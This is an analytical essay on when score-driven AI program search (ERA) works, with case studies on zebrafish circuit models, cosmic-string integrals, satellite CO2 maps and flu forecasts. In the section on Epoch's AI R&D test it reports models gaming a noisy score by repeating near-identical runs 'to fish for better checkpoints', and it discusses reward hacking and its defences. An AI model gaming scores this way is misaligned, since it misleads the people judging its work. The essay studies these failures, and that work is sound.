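**Published methods and libraries** supply parts that already work. ERA's best single-cell program, for example, gets its ComBat step from an existing package. The team also put research ideas into the prompts for the single-cell, zebrafish and satellite tasks, but added none for the integrals and only advice about holidays for the time series.

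**Separate data** don't help the search find better programs. They only serve to check the winner.

### How well each task fits

The table compares the tasks, with each one's poorest fit in bold. The average trial times come from Aygün and colleagues.

| Condition | Single-cell | Zebrafish | Satellite | Time series | Integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | **Cell labels, partly made by software** | Recorded activity | Labelled pixels | Later readings | Exact formulas |
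| Graded score | Average of 13 metrics | Average error | Overlap of regions | Error relative to a simple rule | Logarithm of error |
| Average trial | 8 minutes | **192 minutes** | 16 minutes | **53 minutes, with five tasks skipped** | 1.5 minutes |
| Fixed form | Counts to integrated data | 4 time steps to 32 | Image to label map | Past values to future values | Function to number |
| Existing methods | Nearly 300 tools | Five published models | Pretrained networks | Many forecasting methods | Similar method from 1956 |
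| Separate data | Six other datasets | Other parts of one recording | **Possibly none** | Later readings | **19 similar integrals** |

The zebrafish trials are by far the slowest. The average candidate ran longer than either final forecasting model takes to train, so a time limit might have let the search use much less compute without excluding those models.

Trials on the integrals are quick and the answers are exact, but the need for hand-checking kept the set small. For a new problem, preparing a scorable task may take a scientist more work than running the search.

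ERA scored high despite these poor fits. Slow trials make a search take longer, and imperfect labels and weak test data make its result harder to interpret, but a search can still raise the score in either case.

### Which conditions are necessary?

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, succeeded on problems without known answers. Like ERA, it pairs a language model that rewrites programs with an automatic scorer. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines that leave one side re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

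Nobody knew the maximum size, but a proposed set is easy to check. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point, so a computer can confirm that this third point is missing from the set for all 130,816 pairs. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, had a similarly exact test when it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The search therefore needs a reliable check, with or without a known answer.

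Aygün and colleagues report that ERA also found exact formulas for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. The integral involved had no previously known exact solution. The score measured how closely each formula matched a high-precision numerical calculation at random settings, and the search found six different derivations. In such cases, the user has to invent a score and often revise it.

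These mathematical results didn't need separate data either, because a valid cap set of 512 points is a discovery however the program found it. In some other tasks, the score penalises memorising. In Vals AI's *RSI Index*, for example, AI agents write a program that compresses a known text, and the score counts the size of everything needed to reconstruct it exactly. Storing parts of the text inside the program would increase the total. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2 without internet access, came within 0.6% of the reference program's size.

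It is harder to say whether published methods are necessary. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend much less on the literature than ERA does, and ERA's single-cell searches without advice still beat the leaderboard. But all these language models learned about existing methods in training, so none of the searches was entirely without them. Referee 7 in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that ERA's experiments used orders of magnitude fewer programs than FunSearch's. Running many trials that each take little compute may partly make up for a lack of ideas, although ERA also had a much stronger language model.

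The search needs a graded score to learn from its failures, but it can sometimes succeed without one. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 independent attempts will include a correct solution more than 99% of the time, and a yes-or-no check is enough to find it. Harder problems require a score that gives partial credit.

Any search like ERA's needs three of these conditions: an automatic check, trials that take little enough time and compute to repeat, and output in a form the check can process. The other conditions determine how much progress the search makes and how much people can trust the result.

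### A scored problem that models did not solve

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which most of these conditions held and the models still did badly. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

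Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline, after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the baseline.

The models had fixed metrics, a working baseline and some knowledge of earlier methods, but their trials probably took much more compute than most of ERA's. One of ERA's single-cell searches ran 500 trials. A budget of 3,000 GPU-hours covers that many only if each trial takes six GPU-hours or less.

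The score was also noisy, and both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs. The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". ERA has a milder form of the same problem, because it also keeps the highest score.

Epoch also set a higher standard than the ERA team did, requiring the models to invent something new that worked as well as a recent research advance. Sol made a small improvement, but apparently by copying earlier methods. ERA's satellite programs also used standard techniques, and the team counted them as expert-level because they scored well. By that standard, Sol's result might have counted as a modest success. Part of the contrast with ERA therefore comes from Epoch's requirement of novelty, which a performance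 score doesn't measure.

A lack of published ideas can't fully explain the failure. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the text in a further experiment, but none of the three models matched the paper's result. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. ERA's tree search might have helped here, because it can return to abandoned programs.

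Score-driven search has worked on similar problems. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an evolutionary search found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard method. Another search cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Both searches took only ten rounds, although the language models' ideas tended to stop improving early. The difference from Epoch's result might come from the search, the budget or an easier baseline.

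The table leaves out one condition, which is that people must have left room to improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested agents on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600, so they could make a lot of progress without beating that record.

A record is harder to beat when many people have already worked on the problem. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the history of seven scored problems, including file compression, the chess program Stockfish and fast matrix multiplication. By August 2026, progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them, even though language models had contributed to two. The zebrafish benchmark, by contrast, was still new when ERA's results appeared.

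### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents many of the same advantages but no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days to write a paper. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a prediction model for data tables has become less accurate on new data. An original author reviewed each agent's paper, and the reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

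The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But no program could grade the finished papers, so the agents relied on AI reviewers. In the detector project, all ten rounds of revision got the same verdict, "weak reject", so the agents couldn't tell from the verdicts which revisions had helped. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

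The agents could also change the question. After its first detectors failed, one agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In an ERA search, a program that returned an argument instead of a detector would have failed.

The missing score may not be the only cause. The agents decided when to stop, and both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They also rarely went back to try a completely different approach. A search like ERA's guards against both problems. Kirgis and colleagues retried the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped early, but the new paper had many of the same faults. This is limited evidence about open research in general, because the study covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

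Part of the detector question could become a scorable task. Someone could collect datasets in which a change either did or didn't harm accuracy, and score each program on how well it tells the harmful changes from the harmless ones. On a measure of this kind, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the agent's own detector scored 0.76 for artificial changes but only 0.60 for real ones. Another part of the question is why the method should work for this type of prediction model in particular, and there is no obvious way to score that explanation automatically.

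### Why ERA's successes can't show which condition matters

The ERA team started with problems it could score. It then chose those that mattered to active research, had seen little recent progress and would help a co-author's own work. Referee 9 suspected that the team chose the single-cell task because its benchmark was easy to score.

These are sensible reasons for a scientist to choose a problem, but they may also favour ERA. Progress can be slow because a problem is hard or because few people have tried the obvious improvements. A co-author who needs the result is likely to know the data well and notice when a program makes an obvious mistake.

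The larger difficulty is that the tasks have so much in common. Aygün and colleagues report expert-level results on every task, and Referee 3 complained that the first submission included little about when the method struggles. If every task at least roughly meets all six conditions, any of the 63 possible combinations of those conditions could explain the success. Even a record of every task the team ever tried would show only how often ERA works on tasks like these, not which conditions make it work.

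The failures in the other two studies don't solve this problem, because those studies also used different models, budgets and standards of success. A better experiment would start from a task on which ERA already works and change one condition at a time. The integrals are the best choice because a search of 1,000 programs needs only about 25 CPU-hours. The team could run ten searches with the original set-up and ten with each of these changes:

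- The score counts each answer only as right or wrong.
- The scoring code adds random noise.
- The search uses five integrals instead of 19.
- Programs can't use quad() or any other numerical library.
- A language model ranks the programs by reading them, without running them.

The 60 searches would take about 1,500 CPU-hours, or roughly a day on 64 processors, not counting the language model. Scores from partway through the original searches would also show how much running fewer trials matters. The main work would be checking a larger set of held-out integrals, since 19 can reveal only large differences.

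If partial credit matters as much as the argument above suggests, right-or-wrong scoring should do the most harm on integrals that need several improvements in sequence. Using only five integrals should instead lower held-out scores while search scores stay high.

The opposite experiment would add a score to a problem on which agents failed. ERA could search for a detector using the kind of datasets described above, and the same researcher could then review the best program. If that program were much better than the agents' attempts, it would suggest the agents had been limited by the lack of a score, or of a search that could use one.

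## Does a higher score mean better science?

A higher score means that a program does better at what the score measures, which may not be what a scientist wants to know. A program can predict brain activity almost perfectly and still be wrong about which neurons influence which. ERA has contributed to discoveries since the main experiments, but in the clearest cases people also supplied something besides a score, such as a wiring diagram or a ban on numerical shortcuts.

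### The dispute over discovery

In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 argued that solving a scientific problem, in the strict sense, means reasoning about theory, mechanisms or mathematics. Five of ERA's six tasks were predictive modelling, and only the integrals came close to scientific inference. The referee concluded that the results showed engineering and optimisation, not "genuine scientific discovery".

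The count is slightly off, because the single-cell task is data cleaning, not prediction. The correction doesn't strengthen the case for ERA, though, since Referee 9 called that task preprocessing and said it doesn't lead to new biological insights.

The team replied in February 2026 that it had chosen these tasks because they allow a direct comparison with human experts. It cited two newer studies that used ERA, one on the neural circuits of a simulated zebrafish and one on cosmic strings. It also mentioned unpublished work on how air traffic changes the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects. This causal question is hard to score because nobody can observe the same sky without the planes. The team conceded that much of scientific reasoning consists of "getting to the question", and that ERA doesn't cover all of it.

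In the second round, Referee 1 called ERA "a genuinely strong and innovative approach" to improving software but still recommended against publication. The referee objected to the time series claim and said the team still had too little evidence that ERA "solves scientific problems", since the newer studies had not been peer reviewed. The lack of peer review is a weak reason to discount the cosmic string formulas, because anyone can check them on a computer.

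Referee 7 liked the paper but thought its framing didn't match its contribution. In April, the team toned down the text. They changed "superhuman" to "expert-level" when describing ERA's performance, and replaced "general problem-solving capability" with "general capability for empirical software optimization". In the final abstract, Aygün and colleagues call ERA a system that creates software "whose goal is to maximize a quality metric", which is a fair description of the benchmark results.

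The team had also told the referees that it would add a passage to the discussion separating the benchmarks, which it called predictive engineering, from the newer studies, which it called genuine discovery. Whether the newer studies count as genuine discovery depends on what ERA contributed to each.

### A simulated fish with known wiring

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real zebrafish brain, so researchers can rank models of it only against one another. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated fish. All three authors had also worked on ZAPBench, the benchmark behind ERA's original zebrafish task.

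The simulation, simZFish, has a body four millimetres long with cameras for eyes, and it swims in a virtual dish. Like a real larva, it turns and swims to follow moving stripes. Its circuit models 18 types of neuron on each side of the brain, or 36 units in all.

| Group | Units | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretectum | 8 | Visual input and its own recent activity |
| Late pretectum | 24 | Early pretectum |
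| Command neurons | 4 | Late pretectum and their own recent activity |

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 400,000 one-millisecond time steps, a little under seven minutes, while the fish watched four patterns of moving stripes. They used three patterns for training, validation and testing, and held out the fourth until the end. A program had to predict the activity of all 36 units over 256 steps, given the starting activity, the visual input at each step and whether the fish was in a burst of swimming. The score was the mean absolute error, as in ZAPBench.

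Before running any search, they showed that this score can rank a correct model below a trivial guess. When they removed the visual input from the simulation's own equations, the predictions were worse than assuming that activity never changes. Without input, activity in the true circuit dies away, but the recorded fish was still watching stripes, so its activity continued. With the visual input restored, the error fell to the level of the computer's rounding error. ERA's original zebrafish programs forecast from past activity, so a correct model of the real brain might also have scored badly on that benchmark.

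Lueckmann and colleagues then ran two ERA searches of up to 500 programs each. In one, the prompt contained nothing about the circuit. In the other, it listed the groups, what drives each, and which early units connect to which late units. It left out how strong those connections were and whether they excited or inhibited the late units.

The table compares the best-scoring program from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1.

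| Measure | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar stripes | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Error on new stripes | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |

On familiar stripes, the program without wiring was almost ten times as accurate as the best standard forecasting models. On new stripes, its error was 2,800 times as large, at 14% of the full range of activity.

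The connectivity error measures whether a program has the right mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues changed the activity of one unit slightly and calculated how much each unit changed at the next step. They did this for every pair of units, at 11 levels of activity, and averaged the results. Then they compared the program with the true circuit:

connectivity error = √(sum over all pairs of (effect in program − true effect)²)

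In the true circuit, late pretectum units have no memory and respond only to the early ones. The program without wiring relied mostly on the late units' own previous activity. This shortcut can work on familiar stripes, where the activity of the two groups rises and falls together in the same ways each time, but a new pattern changes that relationship.

Choosing the top scorer made the problem worse. Among the 50 best-scoring programs from that search, the median error on new stripes was 0.008, and the top scorer's error was about 17 times that. Its advantage on familiar stripes was tiny, with an error of 0.00005 against a median of 0.00009. The median connectivity error of the 50 was still 7.58, so even programs with much lower errors on new stripes had the wrong connections.

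Both prompts included a warning that the test would contain unseen patterns and an instruction for the language model to "capture the underlying causal rules". The warning didn't prevent the shortcut, because the score depended only on familiar stripes.

The search with wiring did far better. Its best program reproduced the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the early and late units, including the relative strengths. Google Research describes the result as "interpretable, mechanistically accurate solutions". That is mostly fair, but the prompt had already supplied much of the mechanism, including the order of processing and every link between the early and late units. The program also didn't recover the simulation's simple equation, which is mostly a weighted sum and an S-shaped response curve. It passes each late unit's inputs through a small neural network instead.

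It is also unclear how much the search added, because a person could have written a neural network with the same links, and none of the standard models in the comparison had the wiring. Real recordings will also be harder because they contain noise and miss some of the brain's inputs. Lueckmann and colleagues hope to try the approach on the ZAPBench fish when its wiring map is ready.

The study therefore supports both sides of the dispute. ERA helped to recover a mechanism, as the team said, but only with the wiring diagram. Without the diagram, the search produced excellent predictions but a wrong account of the circuit. Referee 1 was worried about this gap between prediction and explanation.

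### An exact formula for cosmic strings

The cosmic string study used no recorded data at all. A loop of cosmic string would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a common type of loop, the power at each frequency depends on an integral over all directions in space:

I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) f(e₂) dΩ, where f(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the components of the direction along two fixed lines, and α is the angle between those lines. When t is 1 or −1, the numerator and denominator of f are both zero. The integral is still finite, but ordinary numerical methods become unstable near those points, and the usual algebraic expansions become very complicated.

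*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro partly solved the integral. Google Research says this solution covered only square loops, where α is 90 degrees. The physicist who worked on it called the general case the obvious next step and expected that solving it would justify a publication. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) calls the integral "a roadblock in theoretical astrophysics", but Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, who solved the general case in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026), don't claim that it has deep significance for physics.

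Brenner and colleagues had the language model Gemini Deep Think write each proposed solution as both mathematics and a Python function, so that a computer could score the function against a numerical calculation.

A function that computes the integral numerically would get almost a perfect result on this score without containing any formula. The prompt therefore asked for an elegant closed form, and a later prompt ruled out numerical integration. When a method worked, the researchers also banned it and searched again, which produced six different solutions. Deciding what to count as an answer was part of the science, and the score captured only some of that decision.

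The search tried about 600 candidates, and the automatic check rejected more than 80% of them. The best method works as follows:

1. It writes f as a sum of Legendre polynomials P₀, P₂, P₄ and so on, a standard family of functions, with coefficients C₀, C₂, C₄ and so on.
2. A known theorem then turns the integral into a sum: I = 4π × Σ C₂ⱼ² P₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4j + 1), for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. To find the coefficients, it uses a related family, the Gegenbauer polynomials. Their standard formula for coefficients contains a factor of 1 − t², which cancels the troublesome denominator.

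The first coefficient, for example, is

C₀ = ½ ∫₀^(2πN) (1 − cos x)/x dx

The answer is exact, but it is still an infinite sum. For large N, Brenner and colleagues also give a short approximation:

power ≈ 128Gμ² / (π²N² sin²α) × [γ + ln(πN sin α) + cos α × ln tan(α/2)]

where G is the gravitational constant, μ is the string's mass per unit length and γ is about 0.577. For a square loop, the bracket reduces to γ + ln(πN). A reader can confirm this case by hand. Points on a unit sphere satisfy (1 − x²) + (1 − z²) = 1 + y², which splits the integral into two equal parts that are easy to evaluate for large N, and the same bracket comes out.

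The abstract says the AI solved the problem "autonomously", which overstates its independence. The search found the six methods, but in the best one, each coefficient was an infinite sum. A researcher then opened a separate session with a larger version of Deep Think, which found the finite form. The short approximation also took several rounds of prompting. The researchers asked for a formula, compared it with numerical results, and asked for another term when the match wasn't good enough.

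In the separate session, the larger model also corrected another of the six methods, which was missing a factor of 4j + 1. The error had survived even though the search checked every candidate numerically, probably because the score tested only the Python function. A mistake in the written derivation could go unnoticed if the code was right.

Even so, this is a new mathematical result, and it fits Referee 1's definition of solving a scientific problem better than any of the benchmark results. People, the tree search and a model working outside the search all contributed to it.

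### Two defences against reward hacking

Referee 5 complained that the paper barely discussed risks such as reward hacking. The team's defences, as in the single-cell task, were to keep the test data away from the search and to have people read the code.

Held-out data test a program only on the kinds of variation they contain. The winning fish program without wiring had an error of 0.00005 on held-out recordings, but these came from the same three stripe patterns as the training recordings, so they didn't expose the shortcut. Held-out data also can't reveal a fault in the score itself, which was the main worry about the single-cell metrics.

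Lueckmann and colleagues recommend making performance on new kinds of stimulus the main measure of a brain model. This is good advice, but if researchers use a new kind of stimulus to score programs during a search, it is no longer new, and they need another kind for the final test.

People can catch other tricks by reading the code. In the cosmic string study, for example, they would quickly spot a function that integrates numerically or looks up stored answers. The team said it had examined the programs in the paper, and that examining them took far less time than inventing the methods would have.

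But a person can understand every line of a program and still not know what it has learned. The fish program without wiring turns the activity of 36 units into 256 abstract numbers, processes them in three blocks, and turns them back into predictions. Its connections depend on thousands of values set during training, which don't appear in the code. One setting has the comment "Increased weight decay for OOD robustness", where OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. A reader who trusted the comment would have expected the program to work on such data, but it failed there. Lueckmann and colleagues found the problem by running the program on new stripes and measuring its connections.

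### Carbon dioxide from a weather satellite

The same difficulty arises in one of ERA's most practical uses so far. NASA's OCO-2 satellite measures carbon dioxide accurately, but only in a strip about 10 kilometres wide, and it returns to each place every 16 days. The weather satellite GOES-East scans much of the Americas every ten minutes, but it wasn't built to map carbon dioxide.

Sonabend-W, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite*, trained a neural network to estimate carbon dioxide from GOES-East images, weather data and ground reflectance. They don't specify the score that guided ERA's search, but they trained the network to match measurements from OCO-2 and its sister instrument, OCO-3. They used about three million of these measurements from 2017 to 2023 and kept those from 2024 for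 testing.

Google Research calls the result an "AI-developed model", which gives ERA a lot of credit. People chose the inputs and the overall design, in which one network makes a baseline estimate from the place, date and sun's angle, and a second corrects it. ERA tried out details within that design, such as layer sizes.

On the 2024 satellite data, the typical error was 1.42 parts per million, compared with 1.86 for the baseline alone. At five ground stations, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.53 parts per million, about twice the 0.79 for OCO-2. That accuracy is still useful because the satellite covers a much larger area than OCO-2.

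The researchers also retrained the network without some of its inputs. The table gives the typical errors in parts per million.

| Inputs | Compared with OCO-2 | Compared with ground stations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| All except GOES-East | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| All except weather | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.65 |

The table shows that without any GOES-East data, the network keeps about four-fifths of its improvement over the baseline when compared with OCO-2, and about three-quarters when compared with the ground stations. This supports a weaker claim than Sonabend-W and colleagues' conclusion that GOES-East is the network's main source of information. Winds and weather fronts move carbon dioxide, so a network can estimate much of its distribution from the weather. The researchers foresaw this and added random noise to the weather data during training to make the network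 rely more on the satellite.

One purpose of such maps is to check countries' emissions, but a map inferred largely from the weather could score well and still miss a new power plant.

The network has also learned some of OCO-2's mistakes. Around Chicago, rivers falsely appear as lines of low carbon dioxide in both the network's output and the OCO-2 data. Reproducing this error doesn't lower a score based on OCO-2. The ground stations are a better check because they measure carbon dioxide separately, although the researchers made that comparison themselves.

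### Forecasts made before the answer exists

Google's live forecasts of hospital admissions are a stricter test, because nobody can tune a program to admissions that haven't happened yet and no test data can leak. Since November 2025, Google has used ERA's programs to submit weekly flu forecasts for every US state, up to four weeks ahead, and it later added COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Dorfman and Brenner report that by May 2026, Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy of the season for all three viruses. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. He is also a consultant on Google's project, so he isn't fully independent, but others can compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

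This is still predictive modelling, so it doesn't answer Referee 1's objection. But a hospital planning its beds needs accurate forecasts whether or not the program contains a correct theory of how flu spreads.
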